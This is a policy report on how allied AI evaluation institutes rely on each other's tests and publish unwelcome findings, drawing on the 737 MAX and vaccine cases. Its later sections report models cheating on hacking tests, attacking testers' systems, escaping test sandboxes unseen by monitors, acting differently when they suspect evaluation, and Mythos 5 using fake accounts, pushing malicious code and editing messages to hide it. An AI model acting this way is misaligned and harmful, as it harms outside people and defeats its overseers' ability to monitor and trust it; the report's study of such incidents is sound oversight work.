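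*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that US CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, before Japan did, and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, ran their own tests and got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. Because Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, a separate government test is more useful. Japan's institute broadly agreed with CAISI, but it could have contradicted CAISI without losing access to the model.

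### Looking for a comparison on American models

Britain risked little by publishing a shorter lag for Chinese models than Washington had. The finding didn't make any American developer look bad or give one a reason to withhold its next model. It was mildly unwelcome to officials who had relied on a longer lead, but it did no visible harm to relations, since the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared within days. This shows that UK AISI can publish a number that differs from Washington's, but it is weak evidence that the institute could publish a different result about a powerful American model.

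US CAISI has published no comparable study of an American model since the joint tests of Claude and o1 in 2024. In NIST's list of the centre's publications, where the newest entries call it CAISSI, all the separate model evaluations after 2024 are of Chinese models, including ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Tom's Hardware reported in May that the centre has tested unreleased frontier systems, so lack of access isn't the reason.

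By June, the centre had reportedly received an order to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Yet the centre published assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 between July and September. If the report was accurate, the order seems not to have applied to Chinese models, at least at first.

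US CAISI has still published some results for American models, because it uses them as reference points in its studies of Chinese models. In its GLM-5.2 report, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, but GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the other hacking challenges, 71% to 66%. UK AISI published separate evaluations of both models. It called GPT-5.5 one of the strongest models it had tested and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks. Both institutes rank the two models near the top for hacking, but they used different tasks, so their results cannot be compared more closely.

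These figures also cover only measurement. US CAISI published Mythos Preview's score to show how far GLM-5.2 was behind, and did not discuss what that score meant for a bank or a hospital. UK AISI publishes findings about the risks of American models, such as GPT-6 Astra, but there is usually no public American judgement on those risks for it to contradict.

UK AISI could get a better comparison by running ExploitBench and US CAISI's public hacking challenges on the American models it receives, and publishing the results beside US CAISI's scores. Small differences would mean little, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in US CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one, both from July. But if UK AISI measured 40% for a model and US CAISI measured 57%, they would have a specific disagreement to investigate, and could start by comparing their logs.

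## Deciding how far to rely on another authority's finding

UK AISI has enough staff to rerun an American test when it doubts the result. Most allied institutes could do so only occasionally, so they have to decide how much of someone else's work to accept. Medicines regulators have a similar problem, and the World Health Organization gave them guidance on it in *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021). The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) also promotes reliance, because devices are becoming more complex and resources are limited.

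### Four degrees of reliance

Suppose a partner has already tested Heron, the invented American model. An allied institute then has four options.

| Option | What the institute does | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Own full test | Designs, runs and scores its own tests | The developer's word that customers will get the same model |
| Partial repeat | Reruns some of the partner's tasks | The other tasks, and the partner's choice of tasks |
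| Reliance with review | Reads the partner's evidence and draws its own conclusion | That the partner ran the tests properly and kept complete records |
| Recognition | Accepts the partner's decision | All of the partner's work |

WHO defines reliance as giving "significant weight" to another authority's assessment when making one's own decision. Recognition means accepting the other authority's decision without assessing the product again. Recognition usually needs a binding legal basis, and WHO says it should rest on evidence that the other authority's requirements are strict enough to meet one's own.

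A regulator that relies on foreign work remains responsible for its decisions. If Australia's institute used British results to advise hospitals that Heron was suitable, it could not blame UK AISI for any error in that advice. The Australian staff would therefore need to understand the evidence well enough to defend it. WHO also tells regulators to publish a list of the authorities they rely on and why they chose them. Canada's institute could state, for example, that it relies on Britain for hacking tests and on Japan for tests in Japanese.

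A partial repeat is a useful compromise, but a small one catches only large errors. Suppose UK AISI reports that Heron completes 55% of its hacking tasks, while the version on sale in Canada completes only 35%. If Canada's institute reruns 20 tasks and investigates when it gets six successes or fewer, it will notice the difference about 42% of the time. If it reruns 60 and investigates at 25 or fewer, it will notice about 89% of the time. If the Canadian version also completed 55%, either rule would raise a false alarm in 2–3% of repeats.

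### How other regulators accepted the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when regulators rely on an American finding. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved it the same month. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that its engineers had concentrated on the main new features pointed out to them, new compliance problems, and differences between European and American rules. They examined the engines and cockpit displays closely, but nobody had adequately told them that MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down, was new or critical.

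An agreement between the EU and the United States governed how far EASA checked American work. Patrick Ky, EASA's director, said the agreement had led to less and less European involvement since 2011, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, took its data from a single sensor, and when that sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. On 7 November the FAA ordered changes to the instructions for pilots, and EASA endorsed the order and published it the same day, which came close to recognition of the FAA's finding. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, bringing the deaths from the two accidents to 346.

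This time other authorities did not wait for the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the day the FAA announced that it had no data to justify action. EASA followed on 12 March. By then Britain, Australia and Singapore had also grounded it, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. That evening the FAA's acting head still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after Canada had acted, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Preliminary Investigative Findings* (2020).

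The regulators differed mainly over how much evidence they needed to ground the aircraft. EASA acted on early signs that the two crashes had similar causes, while the FAA wanted more data. Some of the FAA's own engineers had recommended grounding the aircraft because of those similarities, according to a review by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, as reported by The Jerusalem Post. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* offers a more favorable interpretation, that the agency was waiting for better data rather than overriding its staff. Either way, the foreign authorities could diverge at this stage without running any tests, because they had the power to ground aircraft and were willing to act on incomplete evidence.

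### What the joint review found

In June 2019 the FAA asked experts from nine foreign authorities, NASA and its own staff to review how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA had delegated a high percentage of approvals to Boeing employees, and the team heard that some of those employees had faced undue pressure. MCAS had become much more aggressive during development, but Boeing had not consistently updated the safety documents to match.

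EASA had thus relied on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing. WHO recommends that authorities base their reliance on the original assessment, but Boeing had done much of that assessment itself. An AI institute would make the same mistake if it adopted an American statement about Heron without noticing that the statement came from the developer's system card.

The review also warned that an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe. An unfinished FAA report from February 2019, which the House Transportation Committee later examined, had found no breach of the rules in Boeing's work on MCAS.

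The original reliance was still defensible. The review team credited American certification with a major role in an excellent safety record of about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. But EASA could not tell from that record whether a new piece of software was safe.

### How Europe and Canada set their own terms

The FAA cleared the modified aircraft on 18 November 2020. Transport Canada's *Statement by Minister Garneau on Federal Aviation Administration's certification of changes* (2020) announced that Canada's requirements would differ. Canada let the aircraft fly again on 20 January 2021, and EASA approved it a week later.

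EASA had audited Boeing and the supplier of its flight control computer, and had flown its own tests. Its pilots also repeated some of Boeing's failure scenarios in a simulator, and their results differed from the expected results Boeing had recorded. Engineers found that a fault in one bundle of wires could move the tail's control surface without a command from the pilots. EASA had missed this problem during the original approval, even though it had made wiring rules one of its priorities.

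Boeing had to change the software and wiring, and pilots had to complete new training. EASA went further on some points. It banned certain high-precision approaches after its simulator tests did not fully show that they were safe. When it set the minimum height for using the autopilot, it also assumed that pilots needed one second to recognise a problem, rather than half a second. Canada introduced a procedure for switching off a false stall warning, with coloured caps to help pilots find the right circuit breakers (Transport Canada, *Government of Canada introduces additional requirements to allow for the return*, 2021).

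The regulators' final requirements differed only modestly. Engineering News' *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX to return* (2021) reports that EASA required the same physical changes as the FAA. These small differences may understate the foreign regulators' influence, since Transport Canada says it helped shape many of the FAA's decisions during the review. Canada also stressed that its extra measures did not mean American aircraft were unsafe, which probably made the disagreement easier for Washington to accept.

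EASA still based its assessment of one failure partly on other authorities' tests, because the pandemic had limited its time on Boeing's simulator. It disclosed this and planned to finish the work later. In a separate directive, EASA (2021) let foreign airlines flying to Europe follow either the American or the European requirements, as long as their pilots completed the training.

Three things made this possible, and allied AI institutes have them only in part.

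| What the regulators needed | Europe and Canada on the 737 MAX | Allied institutes on American models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Both could ground the aircraft and set conditions for its return | Only the EU AI Office has comparable powers, and it has not used them |
| Design data | EASA audited Boeing and a supplier and used Boeing's simulator | Developers decide what to share, except where EU law applies |
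| Their own engineers | About 20 experts at EASA; over 15,000 hours of review in Canada | Over 100 technical staff at UK AISI; 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit |

EASA (2020) wrote that its experts had worked on the aircraft for about 20 months. The EU's AI unit would need more than half its staff to give a single model the same attention, and the model would probably be obsolete before they finished.

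The regulators also had help from Washington and Boeing. The FAA invited foreign authorities to inspect its work, whereas in September 2026 the White House asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI. Boeing needed foreign approval to get its aircraft flying again. In 2017, before the crashes, its chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote that the company "will not allow" foreign regulators to require simulator training, according to the House Transportation Committee, but in January 2020 Boeing itself recommended the training.

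### The same assessment, a different decision

A national authority can also accept another authority's assessment but decide differently. On 7 April 2021 the European Medicines Agency concluded that AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine had a possible link to very rare blood clots, but that its benefits outweighed its risks. On 14 April the Danish Health Authority, which runs Denmark's vaccination policy, dropped the vaccine from its programme. The Danish authority broadly agreed with the agency about the danger. But Denmark had the epidemic under control, had already vaccinated many older people and had other vaccines, so even a small risk was harder to justify there.

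The assessment was partly Denmark's own, because Denmark belongs to the EU and takes part in the agency's work. The EU authorisation still required Denmark to allow the vaccine's sale, but Denmark remained free to decide whether to use it.

The WHO asks regulators to check whether a foreign assessment applies to their own population and conditions. An AI institute could do the same. For example, it could accept an American score for Heron's hacking ability but judge that its own country's hospitals are more exposed to attack than American ones.

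### Where the comparison fails for AI

Aviation regulators judge aircraft against detailed standards, but AI has no agreed pass mark. For example, there is no common rule that a model is acceptable if it completes 55% of a set of hacking tasks but unacceptable if it completes 60%. The American and British institutes also avoid declaring models safe, so an ally usually has no decision to recognise. A government would therefore be wrong to treat an American test score, or Heron's release in the United States, as proof that US CAISI approved the model.

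The evidence is also harder to get. Outside the EU, no allied institute has a legal right to demand it from a developer, and partner institutes generally have no legal duty to share it. Even for medicines regulators, WHO calls the lack of access to complete assessments a major barrier to reliance, and notes that sharing confidential parts may require the manufacturer's consent. AI institutes may also find that the US government has classified its findings.

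Models also change much faster than aircraft or medicines. WHO allows one regulator to rely on another only if both are dealing with essentially the same product, a condition it calls "sameness". A developer can retrain Heron or tighten its filters overnight without changing its name. For an open-weight model, two institutes can compare hashes, short fingerprints computed from the model's files, to confirm that they have the same parameters. For a closed model, they have to trust the developer or check whether the model performs similarly on the same questions.

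### The minimum evidence

Before relying on a partner's result, an institute should see the tasks and how the partner scored them. If the partner keeps its tasks secret, the institute should at least see a random sample that it draws itself. EASA's experience with MCAS shows the danger of letting others decide what to examine.

An institute relying on another authority's finding also needs the test settings: the time and computing limits, the number of attempts, the prompts and tools, the automated grader and the state of the safeguards. Without these, it cannot tell whether a score of 30% reflects a weak model or a short test.

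Transcripts, the full records of what the model did, help reviewers distinguish a lack of ability from a refusal or a broken tool. The institute does not have to read them all. If a broken tool caused 5% of Heron's failures, a random sample of 60 failed attempts would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such case. Reviewers should also read some of the successful attempts, in case the model found the answer by cheating.

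The partner should identify the exact version it tested, give the dates, and list any known differences from the version on sale. It should also agree to report later corrections. WHO wants regulators to keep checking sameness after the first approval, and an AI institute should likewise review its reliance whenever the developer changes the model.

Finally, the report should mark each redaction with who made it and why. A confidentiality agreement and a secure channel may let the institute read material withheld from the public. If US CAISI shares a score for Heron but withholds the transcripts, Canada's institute can quote the score as an American result but shouldn't present it as its own finding. If US CAISI also withholds the version or the settings, Canada's institute should treat the score only as a reason to run its own test.

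## Publishing a finding the developer may dislike

After testing an American model, an institute has to decide what to say about it publicly. Most of the evidence on how allied institutes make this decision comes from Britain, because UK AISI tests more unreleased American models than the others and publishes more about them.

### From the test to the public

Suppose UK AISI finds a way around the safeguards of Heron, the invented American model, three weeks before its release. The testers would first check the result. According to UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, staff read transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation the institute publishes, to check that the model did not raise its score by breaking the rules. The testers would then tell the developer privately, and the developer would decide what to fix. Someone would also have to remove details that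 could help an attacker or expose the company's secrets. After that, the developer might describe the test in Heron's system card, and UK AISI might publish its own account.

| Text | Author | What the developer can do | What is not publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | UK AISI | Decide which weaknesses to fix | Whether it has to reply, and by when |
| System card | The developer | Write, shorten or omit the entry | Whether UK AISI approves the wording |
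| UK AISI's own article | UK AISI | Unknown | Whether the developer sees a draft, and whether it can delay or veto publication |
| Joint research paper | Both | Refuse to put its name to the paper | Whether UK AISI could then publish alone |

The developer has the most control over the system card. Transformer found weaknesses credited to UK AISI in OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards, so these companies do publish some bad news. But they chose which weaknesses to include and how serious to make them sound.

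It is harder to establish who controls UK AISI's own articles. Its April 2026 evaluation of Mythos Preview does not mention any review by Anthropic, but a contract could give the company two weeks with a draft without requiring the article to say so. The three published British memoranda do not cover test results. UK AISI is part of a ministry, so ministers could presumably delay an article too, although there is no public evidence that they have.

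Brundage and colleagues sensibly suggest that private auditors give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors but no undue influence on the conclusions. For Heron, the developer could have five working days to list errors and trade secrets in writing. UK AISI would decide which changes to accept and say in the article that the developer had seen a draft.

Timing also affects what the public learns. UK AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview within about a week of Anthropic's announcement on 7 April. It published its results for Mythos 5.2 on 2 December, at least 20 days after Anthropic's system card for that model, so readers had only the company's account at first.

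### Findings about named American models

Anthropic had little reason to dislike the April evaluation, alarming as it was. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first to finish The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

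UK AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones. In May UK AISI tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, as Shah reported.

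UK AISI's April evaluation of Mythos is weak evidence that the institute will publish something a developer dislikes. As Willison (2026) noted in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the evaluation backed up Anthropic's claims about how good the model was at finding security flaws. A report that a model hacks exceptionally well is a warning to the public, but it also shows customers that the product is powerful.

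Findings about safeguards are less flattering. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summed up two years of research. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that testers could get around every system's safeguards to some extent. It also said that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the report aggregated its results to show broad trends. Aggregated results are useful to a minister but less useful to a hospital choosing between two models. They are also less embarrassing for the company that did worst.

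UK AISI's July 2026 study of cheating was more specific. Every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tasks, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking a computer that was not the target. When testers asked about it afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. UK AISI quoted GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview by name. It left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of one analysis because it lacked full access to their written reasoning.

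The study did not name the model involved in its most striking case. UK AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to break into the institute's testing systems. The institute did not explain the omission, but it may have thought it unfair to single out a model when its own mistake had contributed to the incident.

The December 2026 results were probably less welcome to developers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as monitorable to the extent that overseers can catch it doing something undesirable. It found that many of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it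 might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of one test's runs. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. If the model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence that it behaves well elsewhere.

According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic looked for internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice Mythos 5.2 made, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. This is closer to a measure of how often the model behaved differently than the 96% figure, which does not mean that its behaviour changed in 96% of runs. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card contains little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Still, UK AISI was adding evidence of a problem that Anthropic had already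 disclosed.

UK AISI also tested a newer model under the code name DERWENT and did not name its developer. When models tried to break out of a weakly protected test environment, DERWENT succeeded without alerting the monitor in 32% of the attempts it carried out, compared with 45% for Mythos 5.2. A code name is reasonable for a model the public doesn't yet know about, but if DERWENT is one, UK AISI could identify it once it is on sale so that customers can connect it with the result.

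### The August 2026 incident report

On 4 August 2026 UK AISI published a report that embarrassed both the institute and two developers. The institute had been comparing an old simulated network with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

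The overall rate of 10 in 122, or 8%, understates how often Mythos 5 acted outside the rules. It did so in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, compared with 1 of 35, or 3%, for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI published the numbers needed to calculate these rates.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to try to get malicious code into an open-source project. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. It also left notes offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. UK AISI noticed on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when its security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

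UK AISI admitted several mistakes. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. UK AISI had also kept allowing internet access and had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), was able to resume most evaluation work around 1 October.

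The institute could hardly have kept the incident secret. The malicious code was on GitHub, a public platform for software projects, and at least one outsider had already suspected it. UK AISI also had to warn GitHub and the people its agents had contacted. But outsiders could not have known about the faulty prompts or the missing instructions, so publishing those details is better evidence of candour than disclosing the attack.

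The report was gentler on the developers. It stressed that the public could not buy the models in the form UK AISI had tested, and that the institute's own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Both statements were accurate, and at that stage the institute did not know whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* says OpenAI confirmed the findings.

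UK AISI was harsher once it had more evidence. On 23 October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reported on simulated repeats of the original test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often decided that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results for other companies' models, but said the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

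This is the best example of UK AISI publishing an unfavourable finding about a named American model. It appeared 12 days after the Telegraph reported that the White House had let British testing resume, when UK AISI had an obvious reason to avoid another dispute. An institute afraid of Anthropic could have published nothing more on the matter after the August report.

Anthropic had some influence over how the public received the findings, because it published its own analysis on the same day. It had said in an earlier post that it planned to assess the transcripts from the British test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the British report as independent, and UK AISI uses the same word for Anthropic's work. The shared date suggests that the two coordinated, but it is unclear whether either saw or changed the other's draft. XenoSpectrum's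 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models noticed the test.

### Money, staff and shared work

AI developers have contributed to the Alignment Project, the research fund that UK AISI and Canada's institute announced in 2025. The British government pays UK AISI's testers, who are civil servants, so a developer that withdrew its contribution would not reduce their salaries. The withdrawal could still embarrass the institute and disappoint researchers who had hoped for grants. An official trying to renew a company's contribution might prefer that colleagues not publish a damaging report about its model shortly beforehand. UK AISI could reduce this risk by publishing the size of each contribution and keeping anyone who negotiates them out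 of decisions about test results.

Staff ties probably matter more. The UK's AI Security Institute tells potential recruits that its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They know how frontier models work and what their former employers might leave out, and the institute could not easily replace them. But they may also have friends at those companies or still own shares in them.

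The hope of a future job could influence a tester more than loyalty to a past employer. A tester who wants to join Anthropic next year has a reason to avoid a quarrel with its managers, and may not have told anyone at UK AISI about this plan. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties and a cooling-off period for people moving in either direction between companies and audit work. A long ban would make recruitment harder, since companies can pay much more. A narrower rule would let former OpenAI staff join immediately but keep them off tests of OpenAI's models for a year. It would also take testers off a company's models as soon as they applied for a job there.

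The American institute has similar ties. Transformer reports that its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's newly chosen leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of its hostility towards Anthropic. Having worked for a developer can therefore make an official vulnerable to politicians who dislike that company.

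UK AISI is close to its government as well. According to Transformer, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. She can take an alarming result straight to Downing Street, which is a considerable advantage. But the government also wants investment from AI companies and good relations with Washington, and someone with both jobs may find it hard to ignore those aims when deciding what to publish.

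UK AISI also works jointly with developers, such as in its research with Google DeepMind. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, the institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to contribute to an industry-wide effort. The government had likewise said that the 2025 trends report was not meant to make policy recommendations. This is a proper limit for a body without regulatory powers, but it means UK AISI could report every number honestly and never draw the conclusion developers would dislike most, that a particular model should stay off the market.

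### The structural capture argument

Adan and colleagues use the term "structural capture" for the pressure Meredith Whittaker described on people who depend on a company's infrastructure. UK AISI needs access to a developer's next model to stay useful, and its staff know the developer can refuse. They can usually guess which findings would annoy the company, so they may choose milder wording, a later publication date or a safer topic without anyone asking.

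This pressure should most affect choices with several defensible answers. Staff would find it hard to change a success rate from 73% to 50%, because colleagues could check the logs. But suppose a team can spend October studying either how Heron manipulates lonely users or how to build better monitoring software. Both are worthwhile, so a team that chose the software to avoid a quarrel could still give a good scientific reason.

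A mistaken fear of retaliation can also put pressure on an institute. Four weeks after the incident report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. Until the White House's request became public, a nervous official could reasonably have wondered whether Anthropic was punishing the institute for its report, and might have become more cautious about the next one.

UK AISI has continued to publish weaknesses in the models of companies it depends on. Its October investigation is hard to explain if fear of losing access controlled everything the institute wrote. Anthropic let the institute test a pre-release Mythos 5.2 after the August report, so that report did not end the relationship. The test may have taken place before the October investigation came out, so it is weaker evidence of how Anthropic reacted to the investigation.

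But some criticism is in a developer's interest. If UK AISI never found anything wrong, its name in a system card would reassure nobody. Even an institute that gave in to pressure would probably publish weaknesses that the company had already fixed, or problems that its competitors also had. These publications show that UK AISI can criticise developers, but not how often it decides against doing so.

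Two institutes could each publish 12 unwelcome findings about Heron, even if the first found only 12 and the second found 20 and left out the 8 most damaging. They would look equally candid to readers. Counting more published findings would not help, because readers don't know how many each institute found.

The structural capture argument has the same difficulty in reverse. If UK AISI publishes nothing about a model, it may have given in to pressure, but it may also have found nothing interesting, run out of time, or held back instructions that would help criminals. Someone who already believes in capture can treat every silence as confirmation, even though outsiders can't tell capture from these innocent explanations.

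A register of tests would give outsiders some of the missing information. UK AISI could record the model, the topic and the planned measurements before each test begins, as medical researchers do when they register clinical trials. After the model's release, the institute would mark each test as published, shared only with the developer, or withheld for a stated reason. The entries could stay secret until the release to protect the developer's plans, and would never need to include attack instructions. A parliamentary committee with suitable security clearance could compare a sample of the entries with the institute's files.

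Such a register would let readers tell the institute that published all 12 findings from the one that left out 8. It would not show tests that staff never proposed because they expected the developer to object.

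## Keeping a separate position under US political pressure

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and also argues for American interests abroad. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and gave it a new list of tasks. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) describes mostly technical tasks, including making voluntary agreements with developers, testing models for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and looking for hidden backdoors in rival countries' models. The last task is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

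Some observers thought little had changed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, as quoted by MacKenzie of the same group. The centre kept testing unreleased models, which partly supports his view. But in February 2026 its parent body, NIST, described the centre's work in the Network in openly national terms. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST said the work aimed at practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests".

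Suppose Australia is considering a rule that would keep a hypothetical model, Heron, out of hospitals until its developer adds safeguards. Australia's institute might ask US CAISI for its test results, but CAISI also has the job of opposing the rule if it considers the rule burdensome. The results could still be accurate, and Australia could check them by rerunning some of the tasks. Australia should be more careful with CAISI's opinion on whether the results justify a rule.

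### Three decisions that suited Washington

At a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. About sixty governments and organisations signed it, including Japan, Canada, Australia and the EU. The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. It denied following the United States.

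There is some evidence of American influence beyond the shared refusal. An unnamed Labour MP told the Guardian that Britain had little choice but to follow the United States, and that American companies might stop working with the institute if Britain seemed too restrictive. This shows that someone in the governing party had linked the decision to American pressure, although a backbencher might not know why ministers decided as they did. But the two governments objected to different things. Britain wanted more about security, while the US vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech at the summit to attack excessive regulation. Britain may well have had its own reason for refusing, even though the decision also pleased Washington.

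Three days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected its focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This changed the institute's stated remit, because in 2023 the government had listed bias and misinformation among the harms it would study. The change also removed the subjects most likely to annoy the new American administration. Lutnick complained in June that governments had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations".

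Britain renamed its institute almost four months before the United States did, so it was not copying an American name. The institute had tested models' hacking skills since 2023, and after the change it continued to study whether models deceive their overseers, which most researchers would call a safety question. The change seems to have narrowed the institute's remit slightly and left most of its work the same. Nobody has published documents showing whether ministers considered how the United States would react.

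The Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes this to the group's "evolving priorities" and the need for measurement science to keep up with the technology. American influence is more plausible here than in the British cases because US CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST later wrote that the technical consensus reached there reflected many of CAISI's own efforts.

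Even so, there is no public record of who proposed the new name or whether any member objected, and Britain took over as coordinator at the same meeting. The name also fairly described the members' work, which had mostly been learning how to run tests together. Japan and Canada kept "safety" in their institutes' names, and Australia opened an AI Safety Institute six months later, so if Washington wanted the word to disappear, it had limited success. The Network's choice to base its guidance on a NIST document probably affects the members' work more than the name does.

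### What the technology agreements say about the institutes

In autumn 2025, Britain and Japan each signed a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with the United States, covering AI, quantum computing and other fields. The British text is the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, and the Japanese one is the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025). Each has a single clause about the country's institute.

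| | Britain, 18 September 2025 | Japan, 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership with US CAISI | "Advancing" it | "Advancing and refocusing" it |
| Shared mission | Promote secure AI innovation | Promote AI innovation through a secure and trustworthy "ecosystem" |
| Work named | Measurement, standards, understanding of the most advanced models, exchange of staff | Measurement, industry standards, understanding of advanced models and of uses in particular sectors |
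| Access to unreleased models | Nothing | Nothing |
| Freedom to publish | Nothing | Nothing |
| Start | Alongside substantive progress on a wider trade deal | On signature |
| Legal force | None | None |

The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) announced that the British deal "refocuses" the partnership between the institutes, but the clause Britain signed does not contain the word. British negotiators may have removed the word, or White House press officers may have added it as their own interpretation. Japan accepted the word, which the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) repeats in its summary of the Japanese deal.

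Under Japan's clause, a better understanding of AI models is also meant to "drive continued AI adoption". If Japan's institute found that Heron was unsafe for hospitals, its advice would reduce adoption, at least for a while. The agreement would not stop the institute from publishing, since the text is not binding and a "trustworthy" ecosystem presumably requires publishing some unfavorable findings. But an official who wanted a softer report could cite the clause.

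The United States soon paused implementation of the British deal. ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025), a Reuters report from December, attributes the pause to American concerns about Britain's digital regulation and food standards. According to China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025), the American side cited Section III, which ties the start of the deal to progress on trade. The pause came shortly after the chancellor decided to keep a 2% tax on the British revenues of large technology companies, which raises about £800 million a year. According to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*, a British official called the pause "hardball negotiating" and said "We'll stand our ground".

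None of these complaints was about UK AISI, and the pause did not visibly harm it. The memorandum left existing agreements unchanged, so the institutes could continue under the partnership they signed in 2024. In July 2026 they published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The staff exchange may have suffered, but there is no public account of it.

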